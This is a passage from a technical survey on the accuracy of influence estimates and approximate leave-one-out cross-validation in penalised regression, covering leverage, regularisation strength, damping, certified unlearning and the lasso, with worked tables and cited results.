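Rahnama Rad and Maleki (2018), in *A scalable estimate of the out-of-sample prediction error...*, use the Newton step to approximate them. For a loss $\phi_i(x_i^\top\theta)$ and a smooth penalty, the predicted score of the left-out point is

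$$x_i^\top\hat\theta_{-i} \approx x_i^\top\hat\theta + \frac{\phi_i'}{\phi_i''}\cdot\frac{h_i}{1-h_i},$$

where $\phi_i'$ and $\phi_i''$ are the first and second derivatives at the fitted score. With a squared loss this is the exact PRESS formula. Putting the predicted scores into the loss and averaging gives approximate leave-one-out cross-validation, or ALO. It takes one fit and one matrix inversion.

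Their main theorem applies to any finite dataset with normally distributed features, which may be correlated. They scale the features so that a typical score stays the same size as $d$ grows. They also assume a minimum curvature $\nu$ along the line between the original fit and each refit, and limits on the slope of the loss and on how fast its curvature changes. With high probability, every one of the $n$ predicted scores is then within

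$$\frac{C_o}{\sqrt d}$$

of the exact one. For ridge-penalised logistic regression, and for several other common models, $C_o$ grows no faster than a power of $\log n$. The error in the estimated cross-validation loss has a bound of the same order.

The theorem establishes a rate, but the constant is too large for the bound to be useful in practice. For a logistic regression with as many parameters as data points, and with $\nu$ and the scale of the features set to 1, Rahnama Rad and Maleki's formula gives $C_o \approx 200$ million. Guaranteeing an error below 1 in the scores would then require more than $10^{16}$ parameters. Halving $\nu$ would multiply $C_o by a factor of between 8 and 32. The bound also does not shrink when $d$ is fixed and $n$ grows, which they describe as an artefact of the proof. For that case they prove separately that the error in the cross-validation estimate falls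 faster than $1/n$.

Their simulations are better evidence of how accurate ALO is in practice. They fitted linear, logistic and Poisson regressions with five times as many points as parameters, with equal numbers, and with ten times as many parameters as points. For each model they compared ALO with exact leave-one-out cross-validation at 30 penalty strengths. The two curves were close over a wide range of penalties. ALO became less accurate at very small penalties, particularly with more parameters than points, but the penalty that minimised the cross-validation error was usually well away from those values. (These simulations used penalties with a kink at zero, which need a modified formula.)

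They also tried ALO on recordings from neurons in a rat's brain, with 3,133 observations and 10,000 parameters. Most of the entries in the feature matrix were zero, which violates the assumption of normal features, yet ALO was again close to the exact result. It took 7 seconds, while the exact calculation took almost 17 hours.

Cross-validation with fewer, larger folds is a common way to avoid the many refits of leave-one-out, but it estimates prediction error poorly when there are few data points per parameter. Five-fold cross-validation fits each model to 80% of the data, and with so few points per parameter, losing a fifth of them makes the model noticeably worse. In an example with 250 points and 1,000 features, Rahnama Rad and Maleki found that three-, five- and ten-fold cross-validation all overestimated the prediction error, and that the bias fell as the number of folds rose.

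Correcting for leverage also improves estimates of a training point's effect on the loss at other points. *Newfluence* (2025) tested this in a simulation of ridge-penalised logistic regression with 500 training points and 1,000 features. It compared the estimated and actual effects of every training point on the loss at each of 100 test points. The corrected estimates matched the actual effects much better than ordinary influence estimates did.

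### How the effects are distributed

When $d$ is fixed and $n$ is large, the effect of a point depends almost entirely on that point. When $d$ is proportional to $n$, the effect also depends on all the other data, so no fixed formula gives the effect of a given point. Cui shows that the distribution of effects across the training set is still predictable.

Cui studies the scaled squared effect $n\|\hat\theta-\hat\theta_{-i}\|^2$ for convex losses with a ridge penalty and independent standard normal features. As $n$ and $d$ grow, the histogram of these $n$ values approaches a fixed curve. Averages of smooth functions of the effects converge at a rate of about $n^{-1/4}$.

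The calculation starts with the score $s_{-i}$ that the model fitted without point $i$ gives to that point. Adding the point back changes its score to the solution $s$ of

$$s = s_{-i} - V\phi_i'(s) .$$

The loss moves the score towards a better fit, and $V$ is larger when the other data constrain the score less. The scaled squared effect is then approximately $V_2\,\phi_i'(s)^2$, where $V_2$ is a second constant computed from the Hessian and is the same for all points. The score $s_{-i}$ and the score under the true parameters, which determines the label, are jointly normal. Drawing pairs from their joint distribution and applying the formula gives the limiting histogram.

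For squared loss, the result is a multiple of a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom, so about 5% of the points have a squared effect more than 3.8 times the average. The multiple is proportional to the model's mean squared error on new data, so a model that predicts better depends less on individual points. In logistic regression, the slope $\phi_i'$ is at most 1 in absolute value, so the scaled squared effect is at most $V_2$.

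Cui compared the theory with a simulation of logistic regression that used 4,000 features, 8,000 points and $\gamma = 0.05$. The predicted and actual histograms agreed well. Most points had small or moderate effects, and the number of points dropped quickly as the effects got larger.

On average, the effect was largest for points near the decision boundary, where the predicted probability is 1/2. These points also have the highest leverage, so the influence estimate underestimates their effects by the largest proportion. Among points at the same distance from the boundary, the misclassified ones had larger effects. Far from the boundary, the many points that the model classified correctly had almost no effect, but the few it misclassified had large effects.

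### Groups when the model has many parameters

All of the results for $d$ proportional to $n$ so far concern removing one point. For groups of points, Rubinstein and Hopkins (2025) bound the difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step without requiring $d$ to be small.

The bound holds only if every leverage stays below 1 by a fixed margin and the cross-leverages are small. In a generalised linear model, the cross-leverage of points $i$ and $j$ is $\sqrt{\phi_i''\phi_j''}\;x_i^\top H^{-1}x_j$, which measures how much curvature they share. Two independent vectors with many random features are nearly at right angles, so their cross-leverage is typically about $\sqrt d/n$, while each has a leverage of about $d/n$. At the other extreme, copies of the same point have a cross-leverage equal to their leverage.

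For least squares with normally distributed features and somewhat more points ($n$) than parameters ($d$), an informal calculation suggests that the relative difference between the rescaled estimate and the Newton step is about $k\sqrt d/n$ for the $k$ points with the largest combined effect. With 10,000 points and 5,000 parameters, this is roughly 7% for ten points, ignoring constants. By contrast, the influence estimate would miss about half of the effect of even one point.

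### Real data with fewer and fewer points

Rubinstein and Hopkins used 40,000 IMDB film reviews to test how the ratio of points to parameters matters outside simulations. The language model BERT converted each review into 512 numbers, and a logistic regression with a weak penalty used these to predict whether the review was positive. They drew random subsamples of various sizes to reduce $n$ while keeping $d$ at 512. From each subsample they removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the reviews, then compared the estimated and actual changes in the loss on the training data, including the removed reviews.

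When there were many more reviews than parameters, the ordinary and rescaled influence estimates were similar. As the number of reviews fell towards the number of parameters, the ordinary estimates became much less accurate, while the rescaled ones stayed close to the refits. The leverages explain most of this difference. They sum to at most 512, so their average is at most 1.3% in the full dataset but could be as high as 51% with 1,000 reviews. Rubinstein and Hopkins acknowledge that the rescaled estimates were also imperfect in some of the subsamples. The experiment removed groups of reviews, so it does not isolate the error for a single review.

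A smaller test in the same paper does remove single points. The training data were 9,600 pictures of trucks and cars, with 2,048 features each. Rubinstein and Hopkins added a test picture with the wrong label to the training set, fitted the model, and estimated how removing the picture would change the model's score for it. They repeated this with other pictures. The influence estimates were generally too small, but dividing them by $1-h_i$ brought them much closer to the actual changes.

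## How does the strength of regularisation change the error?

A stronger penalty usually makes the influence estimate more accurate. But when training points far outnumber parameters, the penalty that gives the best predictions is too weak to change the estimate's error much. The penalty has a large effect on this error when the model has about as many parameters as training points.

### Three effects of a penalty

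The term $\frac\lambda2\|\theta\|^2$ adds $\lambda$ to the curvature of the objective in every direction. This raises the lowest curvature, on which most of the error bounds depend. It lowers leverage, because each point contributes a smaller share of the total curvature. It also shrinks the parameter change being estimated, because the same gradient moves the parameters less when the curvature is higher.

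In ridge regression the relative error equals the leverage, so stronger regularisation reduces it only by lowering the leverage. Stronger regularisation also shrinks the change caused by leaving out a point, which reduces the absolute error but not the relative error. Together, these two effects explain why a penalty of 100 cut the absolute error to about a quarter in the earlier balanced design with 100 points.

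For other losses, a smaller change improves the relative error too, because the curvature has less distance over which to vary. With a single parameter, the second-order expansion gives

$$\text{relative error} \approx h_i - \frac{F'''u}{2H},$$

where $u$ is the influence estimate of the change and $F'''$ is the third derivative of the objective. The penalty increases $H$ but adds nothing to $F'''$, because its own curvature is constant.

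### A penalised intercept

All of these effects appear in the intercept-only logistic model. We again use the dataset of 100 points with a single positive, remove that positive, and add the penalty $\frac\lambda2\theta^2$.

| $\lambda$ | Fitted probability | Actual change | Influence estimate | Relative error | Leverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | no finite refit | −1 | – | 1.0% |
| 0.1 | 1.4% | −0.999 | −0.656 | 34% | 0.9% |
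| 1 | 4.1% | −0.210 | −0.193 | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10 | 16.9% | −0.0350 | −0.0345 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| 100 | 40.3% | −0.00482 | −0.00481 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

The absolute error falls 38-fold between $\lambda = 1$ and $\lambda = 10$, because the change from retraining is six times smaller and the relative error is about six times lower. At weak penalties, most of the error comes from the change in curvature between the original fit and the refit, and leverage explains little of it. At $\lambda = 100$, leverage explains nearly all of the error.

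Strong regularisation also makes the model worse. At $\lambda = 10$ the fitted probability is 17%, although only 1% of the points are positive. Analysts often avoid this by leaving the intercept out of the penalty, as Koh and colleagues did in their experiments. The penalty then no longer guarantees curvature in the direction of the intercept, and removing the only positive point still leaves no finite refit, however large $\lambda$ is.

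A stronger penalty can also make the estimate worse for an individual point, because it changes the fit as well as the curvature. Suppose a logistic regression has one feature and no intercept. A hundred points have $x = 1$, 73 of them positive, and another positive point has $x = 10$. Without a penalty, the model is almost certain about the outlying point, so the point has a leverage of 0.02%, and removing it moves the parameter by 0.00002. With $\lambda = 50$, the model is less confident, and the point has both a larger gradient and more curvature. Its leverage rises to 5.1%, removing it moves the parameter by 0.0056, and the relative error of the influence estimate rises from 0.02% to 5.1%. This can't happen in ridge regression, where the curvature of a point does not depend on the fit.

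### The 1/λ³ terms

The two-step argument bounds the distance from the Newton step to the refit by $M\|g_i\|^2/(2\mu^3)$. If the penalty is the only guaranteed source of curvature, then $\mu = \lambda$ and the bound is proportional to $1/\lambda^3$. Two of the three factors of $1/\lambda$ come from the bound on the Newton step's length, which is squared. The third comes from converting the gradient that remains after the step into a distance from the refit.

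For the penalised intercept, we can compare this bound with the actual error of the Newton step:

| $\lambda$ | Actual error of the Newton step | Bound with $\mu = \lambda$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.34 | 4,600 |
| 1 | 0.015 | 4.4 |
| 10 | 0.00023 | 0.0033 |
| 100 | 0.0000004 | 0.0000017 |

At $\lambda = 100$, most of the curvature comes from the penalty, and the bound is about four times the error. At $\lambda = 0.1$, most of the curvature comes from the data, which the bound does not account for, so the bound is more than 10,000 times too large.

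### The cone

The gap between the influence estimate and the Newton step depends on $\lambda$ differently. When the removed points are copies of a single training point, the Newton step is at most $1 + \sigma_{\max}/\lambda$ times the influence estimate, where $\sigma_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian without the penalty. This bound holds because the removed points contribute at most a fraction $\sigma_{\max}/(\sigma_{\max}+\lambda)$ of the total curvature in any direction.

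Koh and colleagues describe the result as a cone. On a graph of estimated against actual effects, every such removal lies between lines of slope 1 and $\lambda/(\lambda+\sigma_{\max})$, apart from terms of order $1/\lambda^3$. For self-loss, the curvature of the loss widens the cone, and the largest possible ratio of actual to estimated effect is $1 + \frac{3\sigma_{\max}}{2\lambda} + \frac{\sigma_{\max}^2}{2\lambda^2}$.

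| $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$ | Largest ratio, test prediction | Largest ratio, self-loss |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.1 | 1.16 |
| 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 11 | 66 |
| 0.01 | 101 | 5,151 |

The cone is narrow only if the penalty $\lambda$ is larger than $\sigma_{\max}$, the largest curvature of the data in any direction. In ridge regression, setting $\lambda = \sigma_{\max}$ shrinks every coefficient, measured along the eigenvectors of $X^\top X$, to half its least-squares value or less, which few analysts would accept. Koh and colleagues acknowledge that $\lambda/\sigma_{\max}$ was quite small in their experiments. The cones were therefore wide in theory, but the measured effects stayed close to a curve inside them.

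In the balanced ridge design with 1,000 points, 10 features and $\lambda = 10$, the cone permits an actual effect up to 101 times the estimate. A typical point has a leverage of about 1%, so the actual effect of removing it is about 1.01 times the estimate. The actual effect reaches the edge of the cone only if the removed points supply all the curvature that the data have in some direction, and an ordinary point in a large dataset supplies far less than that.

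### Penalties chosen for prediction

Rubinstein and Hopkins object to bounds that rely on the penalty alone because the $\lambda$ that gives the best predictions is only of order $d$.

The balanced design makes it easy to see where that rate comes from. Suppose the true coefficients are $\theta^\star$ and the noise in the outcomes has variance $v$. Ridge regression multiplies the least-squares coefficients by $n/(n+\lambda)$, which reduces their noise but biases them towards zero. The expected squared distance from the truth is

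$$\frac{\lambda^2\|\theta^\star\|^2 + n\,d\,v}{(n+\lambda)^2}, \qquad\text{which is smallest at}\qquad \lambda = \frac{d\,v}{\|\theta^\star\|^2} .$$

The best $\lambda$ doesn't depend on the number of points, which cancels out. It is proportional to the number of parameters and to the ratio of noise to signal, so the best $\gamma$ is of order $d/n$. Rubinstein and Hopkins cite a 2018 result by Edgar Dobriban and Stefan Wager for the $d/n$ rate. The same formula holds for independent standard normal features.

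The penalties that Koh and colleagues chose by cross-validation fit this pattern loosely:

| Dataset | $n$ | $d$ | $\gamma$ | $\lambda = n\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 0.022 | 40 |
| Enron (spam) | 4,137 | 3,289 | 0.001 | 4.1 |
| Diabetes | 20,000 | 127 | 0.00022 | 4.4 |
| CDR (chemicals and diseases) | 24,177 | 328 | 0.0001 | 2.4 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 55,000 | 784 | 0.001 | 55 |
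| MultiNLI | 392,702 | 600 | 0.0001 | 39 |

The largest dataset has over 200 times as many points as the smallest, but $\lambda$ ranges only from 2.4 to 55 and shows no clear trend with $n$. Nor does $\lambda$ follow $d$ closely, since the features differ in scale and in how well they predict. For CDR and MultiNLI, the chosen $\gamma$ was the smallest of the ten values tried, so an even weaker penalty might have done better.

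If $\lambda$ stays the same as the dataset grows, $M$ and the bound $M\|g_i\|^2/(2\lambda^3)$ both grow in proportion to $n$. Ten times as much data makes the bound ten times larger, although in a well-behaved model the actual error becomes a hundred times smaller. The bound shrinks only if $\lambda$ grows faster than $n^{1/3}$, and it shrinks faster than the effect of removing the point, which is of order $1/n$, only if $\lambda$ grows faster than $n^{2/3}$.

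The error can be small even when the penalty is weak, but a proof of this has to include the curvature from the data, as the local bound of Rubinstein and Hopkins does.

The next table shows how much a penalty chosen for prediction improves the influence estimate. It covers ridge regression with standard normal features and as much signal as noise, where $\gamma = d/n$ predicts best. The values come from solving the previous section's two equations for leverage in the limit of a large dataset.

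| $d/n$ | Relative error, penalty near zero | Relative error, best penalty for prediction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 0.99% |
| 0.1 | 10% | 9% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 29% |
| 1 | 100% | 38% |
| 2 | 100% | 44% |

The penalty changes the relative error by a hundredth of its value when there are a hundred training points per parameter. When there are as many parameters as points, it raises the share of the effect of removing a point that the estimate captures from zero to 62%. With more signal and less noise, the best penalty is weaker and reduces the error less.

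### Measurements at different penalties

Stronger regularisation reduced the error when Koh and colleagues tested influence estimates on Diabetes, Enron, Dogfish and a random tenth of MNIST. They fitted logistic regressions to each dataset over a range of penalties. At every penalty they removed groups of between 0.25% and 25% of the training points, refitted, and compared the estimated and actual changes in a test prediction (except for MNIST, which has ten classes), a test loss and the self-loss. Stronger regularisation also generally raised the rank correlation between the estimated and actual changes, which measures how well the estimates order the groups.

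Regularisation should matter most on the Dogfish dataset, which has more features than photographs. In their 2025 paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins varied $\lambda$ on this dataset, removed groups of 0.1% to 5% of the photographs, and compared estimates of the self-loss with the results of refitting. The influence estimates were accurate only when $\lambda$ was large, where they agreed with the rescaled estimates. The rescaled estimates were accurate at every $\lambda$ tested. This suggests that leverage is the main source of the error, because the rescaling corrects for leverage.

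In the same paper, Rubinstein and Hopkins ran their main comparison on Dogfish at the penalty that Koh and colleagues had used, and the influence estimates were typically too small. An analyst could make them accurate by increasing $\lambda$ further, but the estimates would then apply to a different model that predicts less well. Dividing each estimate by $1-h_i$ corrects most of the error without changing the model.

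Both experiments removed groups of points, so their results combine the effect of $\lambda$ on single points with its effect on interactions between points. At each penalty, the error should be smaller when only one point is removed.

A similar trend appears in neural networks, where the L2 penalty is called weight decay. In one experiment in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020), raising the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 increased the rank correlation between estimates and refits from 0.47 to 0.72. The stronger penalty also lowered the curvature of the loss considerably, whereas in a convex model with a fixed Hessian it can only add curvature, so the explanation for ridge regression does not directly apply.

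### Choosing λ by approximate cross-validation

An analyst who chooses the penalty $\lambda$ by cross-validation could pick the wrong value if the approximation is accurate at some values and poor at others. A guarantee of accuracy at a single $\lambda$ is therefore not enough.

Wilson and colleagues prove $1/n^2$ bounds on the gap between approximate and exact cross-validation error, with the same constants for every penalty in a chosen range. The penalty in that range that minimises the approximate error therefore nearly minimises the exact error too.

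A $\lambda$ that nearly minimises the cross-validation curve can still be far from the $\lambda$ that minimises it. Wilson and colleagues give an example with a squared loss, a ridge penalty and two parameters in which the curve has more than one minimum. They therefore compare the fitted parameters instead of the penalties. Under the assumptions of the error bounds, the parameters selected by exact and approximate cross-validation are within order $1/\sqrt n$ of each other. This bound is no smaller than the typical distance between the fitted parameters and the population's, so using approximate instead of exact cross-validation could change the parameters as much as drawing a different sample would.

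With further assumptions the distance drops to order $1/n$. The Hessian must be bounded, the range must include $\lambda = 0$, and the penalty must have a non-zero slope at the unpenalised fit, which for ridge means that the unpenalised parameters are not all zero. Under these conditions, Wilson and colleagues show that the distance between the fits at any two penalties is at most of order

$$\max\Big(\frac1n,\;\sqrt{\Delta}\Big),$$

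where $\Delta$ is the difference between their approximate cross-validation errors. For the two selected penalties $\Delta$ is of order $1/n^2$, and its square root is of order $1/n$. The approximation then adds much less uncertainty than the sampling of the data.

Because the range includes $\lambda = 0$, the data must supply enough curvature without any help from the penalty, even after the loss of a point. That rules out models with more parameters than points, and the constants get worse as $d$ approaches $n$. Ridge regression shows how badly the selection can then fail. Predicting each left-out point with its influence-estimated parameters multiplies the exact residual by $1-h_i^2$, as shown earlier. For standard normal features the leverages are all close to some $h$, so the estimated cross-validation error is $(1-h^2)^2$ times the exact one. If the noise variance and $\|\theta^\star\|^2$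 are both 1, the exact error approaches

$$\frac{1+(1-hn/d)^2}{1-h^2n/d}$$

in large datasets. Minimising each version over $\gamma$ gives the following choices.

| $d/n$ | Best $\gamma$ | $\gamma$ chosen with influence estimates | Prediction error at best $\gamma$ | Prediction error at chosen $\gamma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 1.41 | 1.60 |
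| 1 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.62 | grows without limit |

With ten points per parameter, the slightly weaker penalty barely increases the model's error. With one point per parameter, the influence version always selects a weaker penalty, because it underestimates the error most where the model overfits most. The Newton step gives the exact curve here and selects the best $\gamma$ in every row.

### Deleting data from a trained model

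Machine unlearning with a formal guarantee depends on the error bound as well as the error. The goal is that nobody can tell from the released parameters whether the model was updated after a deletion or trained without the deleted data.

*Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) describes a method that Sekhari and colleagues proposed in 2021. The method takes one Newton step from the old parameters towards the refit, then adds Gaussian noise to hide the remaining error. The usual guarantee, with parameters $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, is that for any set of outputs, the probability that the output falls in that set after a deletion is at most $e^\varepsilon$ times the probability after retraining, plus $\delta$, and vice versa.

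The noise has to cover the largest error that any permitted deletion could cause. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026), in *Less Noise, Same Certificate*, use a standard rule for its standard deviation:

$$\frac{\text{largest possible error}}{\varepsilon}\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)} .$$

For the Newton step and $k$ deleted points, the usual bound on that error is

$$\frac{k^2L^2C_H}{2n^2\gamma^3} = \frac{n\,k^2L^2C_H}{2\lambda^3},$$

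where $L$ is the largest possible gradient of one point and $C_H$, as before, limits how fast one point's Hessian can change. The noise inherits the factor $1/\lambda^3$.

For the penalised intercept with 99 retained points, $L = 1$ and $C_H = 0.0962$. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.00001$, the noise at $\lambda = 1$ has a standard deviation of 23, far larger than the refitted intercept of −3.4, even though the Newton step's actual error is only 0.015. At $\lambda = 10$ the standard deviation drops to 0.023, which is small compared with the refitted intercept of −1.6.

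A larger penalty therefore makes deletion easier but moves the model away from the one the analyst wanted. *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) describes this trade-off for a deletion method based on gradient descent. Stronger regularisation changes the training objective more, but it also makes the fit less sensitive to single points, so the method needs less noise.

Published rates can hide how much depends on the penalty. Regehr, Kamath and Lowy (2026), in *Near-Optimal Machine Unlearning Utility for Smooth Strongly Convex Losses*, compare methods by their excess risk, meaning how far the expected loss on new data exceeds the lowest possible value. Retraining without $k$ points has an excess risk of order

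$$\frac1n+\Big(\frac kn\Big)^2,$$

and the noise of the Newton-step method adds a term of order $d^2k^4/(\varepsilon^2n^4)$. The extra term stays below the $(k/n)^2$ that retraining incurs anyway as long as $k$ is below about $\varepsilon n/d$, so for a few deletions from a big dataset the noise looks almost free. But these rates treat the strong convexity of the average loss as a constant. If it comes only from a penalty with $\gamma$ of order $d/n$, the noise in the formula above grows with $n$ instead of shrinking.

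According to *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), an older Newton-based method has a milder dependence, with noise proportional to $1/(\gamma^2n)$. The two-step argument suggests why a factor of $1/\gamma$ is missing. The gradient left after a Newton step is proportional to $1/\gamma^2$, and the third factor enters only when a proof converts that gradient into a distance. A method that adds noise to the training objective only has to hide the gradient. The noise still moves the parameters by an amount inversely proportional to the curvature, but this is the actual curvature of the objective, including the data's contribution.

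Heinzler and colleagues use the curvature of the data more directly. The noise rules come from differential privacy, a stricter standard that has to hide a point whatever the other data are. Unlearning only compares two models based on the same retained data, so the deletion method and the retraining can both set the noise according to those data without revealing anything about the deleted points. If the retained data guarantee a minimum curvature of $\lambda_R$ where the penalty alone guarantees $\lambda$, the noise is multiplied by $(\lambda/\lambda_R)^3$. Raising the guaranteed curvature fivefold would cut the noise 125-fold. They leave open how to compute such quantities quickly enough to preserve the time saved by not refitting.

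A second Newton step also reduces the noise needed to hide the error, because it makes the error smaller. *Certified Data Removal Under High-dimensional Settings* (2025) tested this on ridge-penalised logistic regression with as many parameters as data points. For a fixed number of deletions, the error fell as $d^{-1/2}$ after one step and as $d^{-3/2}$ after two.

### Damping is not a penalty

People who compute influence estimates often use damping, which adds a constant $\tau$ to the diagonal of the Hessian, so that $H^{-1}g_i$ becomes $(H+\tau I)^{-1}g_i$. Damping makes the matrix easier to invert, and in the formula it looks the same as a larger $\lambda$. But damping changes only the estimate, while a larger $\lambda$ also changes the fitted model and the refit, because the penalty is part of the training objective.

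In ridge regression the undamped influence estimate is already too small, and damping shrinks it further. In the balanced design with 100 points, 10 features and no penalty, the estimate for a typical point is 90% of the actual change from leaving that point out. A penalty of 100 makes the actual change smaller and raises the estimate to 95% of it. With no penalty, damping of 100 halves the estimate but does not change the refit, so the estimate is only 45% of the actual change. When the features have unequal variances, damping shrinks the estimate most along the directions with least curvature. The estimated change in a test prediction can then grow or shrink, because the contributions of different directions no longer cancel in the same way.

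*If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022) identifies the refit that a damped estimate does approximate. It minimises

$$F(\theta) - \ell_i(\theta) + \frac\tau2\|\theta-\hat\theta\|^2 .$$

The extra term pulls the parameters towards their old values $\hat\theta$, not towards zero as the L2 penalty does. Its slope is zero at $\hat\theta$, so it leaves the starting point unchanged and only limits how far the parameters move from there.

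In the intercept-only model with one positive point among 100 and no penalty, the damped estimate of the change in the intercept is −0.0901 when $\tau = 10$. Refitting with the extra term changes the intercept by −0.0905, so the estimate is accurate to within 0.5% for that refit. But the ordinary leave-one-out refit still has no finite solution.

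## What happens when the penalty has a kink, as in the lasso?

For the lasso, the influence estimate works about as well as it does for least squares, provided that removing the point leaves the same coefficients at zero. If a coefficient reaches zero or leaves it, the error can be as large as the effect itself. The lasso is a linear regression with an L1 penalty, which is proportional to the sum of the absolute values of the parameters:

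$$F(\theta) = \sum_{i=1}^n \ell_i(\theta) + \lambda\sum_{j=1}^d|\theta_j| .$$

This penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero, so fitting the model also selects features. Analysts use it with logistic regression too.

### Why the derivation fails

Deriving the influence estimate requires the second derivative of the penalty. The function $|\theta_j|$ has slope $-1$ below zero and $1$ above it, so its second derivative is zero everywhere except at $\theta_j = 0$, where it doesn't exist.

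At the minimum, the slope of the summed loss with respect to a non-zero coefficient is $\lambda$ or $-\lambda$, which cancels the slope of the penalty. For a coefficient at zero, the slope of the loss can be anywhere between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$.

A tiny change in the weight of a data point moves these slopes slightly. A zero coefficient whose slope is strictly inside the limits stays at zero, and the other coefficients respond smoothly. The fit therefore still has a derivative in the data weights, except when the slope for a zero coefficient is exactly at a limit. But removing a point reduces its weight to zero. As the weight falls, a slope can reach its limit, so that a new coefficient enters the model, or a selected coefficient can reach zero and stay there. The influence function doesn't account for either change, because it uses only the derivative at the original fit.

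### Keeping the selected set fixed

The usual repair ignores these events. It keeps the zero coefficients at zero and applies the ordinary formula to the rest. Let $S$ be the set of $s$ non-zero coefficients, and let the subscript $S$ restrict a vector or matrix to them. The estimate is

$$\hat\theta_{-i,S} \approx \hat\theta_S + H_S^{-1}g_{i,S},$$

where $H_S$ is the Hessian of the summed loss for the selected coefficients. The L1 penalty adds nothing to it. Replacing $H_S$ with the Hessian of the remaining points gives the fixed-set Newton step.

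Smoothing the kink leads to the same formula. Auddy, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Approximate Leave-one-out Cross Validation for Regression with $\ell_1$ Regularizers (extended version)*, use the smooth function

$$\frac1\alpha\Big(\log(1+e^{\alpha\theta_j}) + \log(1+e^{-\alpha\theta_j})\Big),$$

which is never more than $2\ln 2/\alpha$ above $|\theta_j|$. Its curvature at zero is $\alpha/2$. As $\alpha$ grows, this curvature pins the zero coefficients in place, while the curvature at any non-zero value vanishes.

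For the lasso, the leverages computed within $S$ add up to $s$ if $H_S$ is invertible. If the selected set and the signs of its coefficients stay the same when point $i$ is removed, the earlier ridge algebra applies with $X_S^\top X_S$ as the Hessian. The influence estimate then has relative error $h_i$, which averages $s/n$ instead of $d/n$, and the Newton step is exact. The computation also requires factoring only an $s\times s$ matrix.

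### One coefficient by hand

Take $n$ numbers $x_i$ with sum $t$, and fit one coefficient with the loss $\tfrac12(x_i-\theta)^2$ and the penalty $\lambda|\theta|$. For positive $\theta$ the slope of the objective is $n\theta - t + \lambda$, which is zero at $\theta = (t-\lambda)/n$. This solution is valid only if $t>\lambda$. The negative side works the same way, and in between the minimum is at zero:

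$$\hat\theta = \frac{\text{sign}(t)\,\max(|t|-\lambda,\,0)}{n} .$$

This operation is called soft-thresholding. It moves the sum towards zero by $\lambda$ and stops if it gets there.

Suppose 100 numbers have a sum of 100 and include a 20 and a −20.

| $\lambda$ | Number removed | Original fit | Refit | Influence estimate | Newton step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 0.5 | 0.303 | 0.305 | 0.303 |
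| 90 | 20 | 0.1 | 0 | −0.099 | −0.101 |
| 110 | −20 | 0 | 0.101 | 0 | 0 |

In the first row the coefficient stays in the model, and the influence estimate misses 1% of the change, a fraction equal to the leverage. In the second row the sum drops to 80, below $\lambda$, so the coefficient stops at zero, but the influence estimate crosses zero and predicts about twice the actual change. In the third row the coefficient starts at zero, so the formula predicts no change whichever point is removed, but removing the −20 raises the sum above $\lambda$ and the coefficient becomes nonzero.

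Removing the 20 switches the coefficient off only if $\lambda$ is at least 80 and below 100. With 10,000 numbers of the same mean, the range would be 9,980 to 10,000, a much smaller share of the possible values, so more data makes a switch less likely. When a switch does happen, the Newton step is wrong by up to $|x_i|/(n-1)$, which is of the same order as the effect of removing the point.

### Keeping the penalty in the Newton step

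Wilson and colleagues propose a different estimate, based on the proximal Newton method, which replaces the loss on the remaining points with a quadratic but keeps the penalty and its kink unchanged. Minimising the sum of the two can set coefficients to zero or make zero coefficients nonzero. With a squared loss, the quadratic equals the loss, so the estimate matches the exact refit in all three rows of the table.

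The earlier two-step argument for smooth penalties extends to this estimate. The estimate and the refit minimise objectives with the same penalty, so the objectives differ only in the part of the loss that the quadratic leaves out. The error has the same bound as before, $M\|g_i\|^2/(2\mu^3)$, except that $\mu$ and $M$ now describe only the summed loss on the remaining points. The bound holds even if the selected set changes, but $\mu$ has to come from the data or an added ridge term because the L1 penalty adds no curvature.

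Wilson and colleagues prove guarantees for cross-validation with the proximal estimate and show that earlier extensions to nonsmooth penalties do not satisfy them. The one-coefficient model shows how the fixed-set formula can fail. Let half of the $n$ numbers be 3 and half −1, and set $\lambda = n$, so that the sum is exactly at the threshold. The fitted coefficient is zero, so the fixed-set estimate of the cross-validation error is just the training error. But removing any −1 makes the coefficient nonzero. The estimate is too low by 0.0051 for 100 numbers and by 0.00050 for 1,000, so its error falls as $1/n$ instead of $1/n^2$. This value of $\lambda$ is unlucky, but a guarantee for a range of penalties has to hold there too.

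The drawback is computation. Each left-out point requires a new L1-penalised quadratic problem, which for the lasso is the same problem as refitting.

### When the selected set is stable

The fixed-set formula needs no such optimisation, and Stephenson and Broderick (2020), in *Approximate Cross-Validation in High Dimensions with Guarantees*, prove that it is safe under certain conditions. They assume that only a few features have non-zero coefficients in the population. If every leave-one-out refit and every approximation selects exactly these features, the error equals the error in a smaller problem containing only those features, so it depends on the number of relevant features and not on $d$.

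For linear regression, they show that this happens with probability above 0.999999999 in large enough datasets if the following conditions hold. The features must be independent with light tails, and the irrelevant ones must not be too predictable from the relevant ones. The total number of features may grow almost exponentially with $n$, but the number of relevant ones must grow more slowly than about $n^{2/5}$. The penalty strength $\lambda$ must be at least of order $\sqrt{n\log d}$, and every relevant coefficient must be large enough to stay nonzero under that penalty. A similar theorem for logistic regression also assumes a minimum curvature, which they observed in simulations but could not derive from the other assumptions.

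To see where the condition on $\lambda$ comes from, suppose a regression has 10,000 points, noise with variance 1, and 1,000 irrelevant features that are standard normal and nearly uncorrelated. An irrelevant feature enters the model if the sum of its products with the noise exceeds $\lambda$ in absolute value. These sums have a standard deviation of 100, and all 1,000 are usually below 400 in absolute value. For a relevant feature with a true coefficient of 0.1, the corresponding sum is about 1,000.

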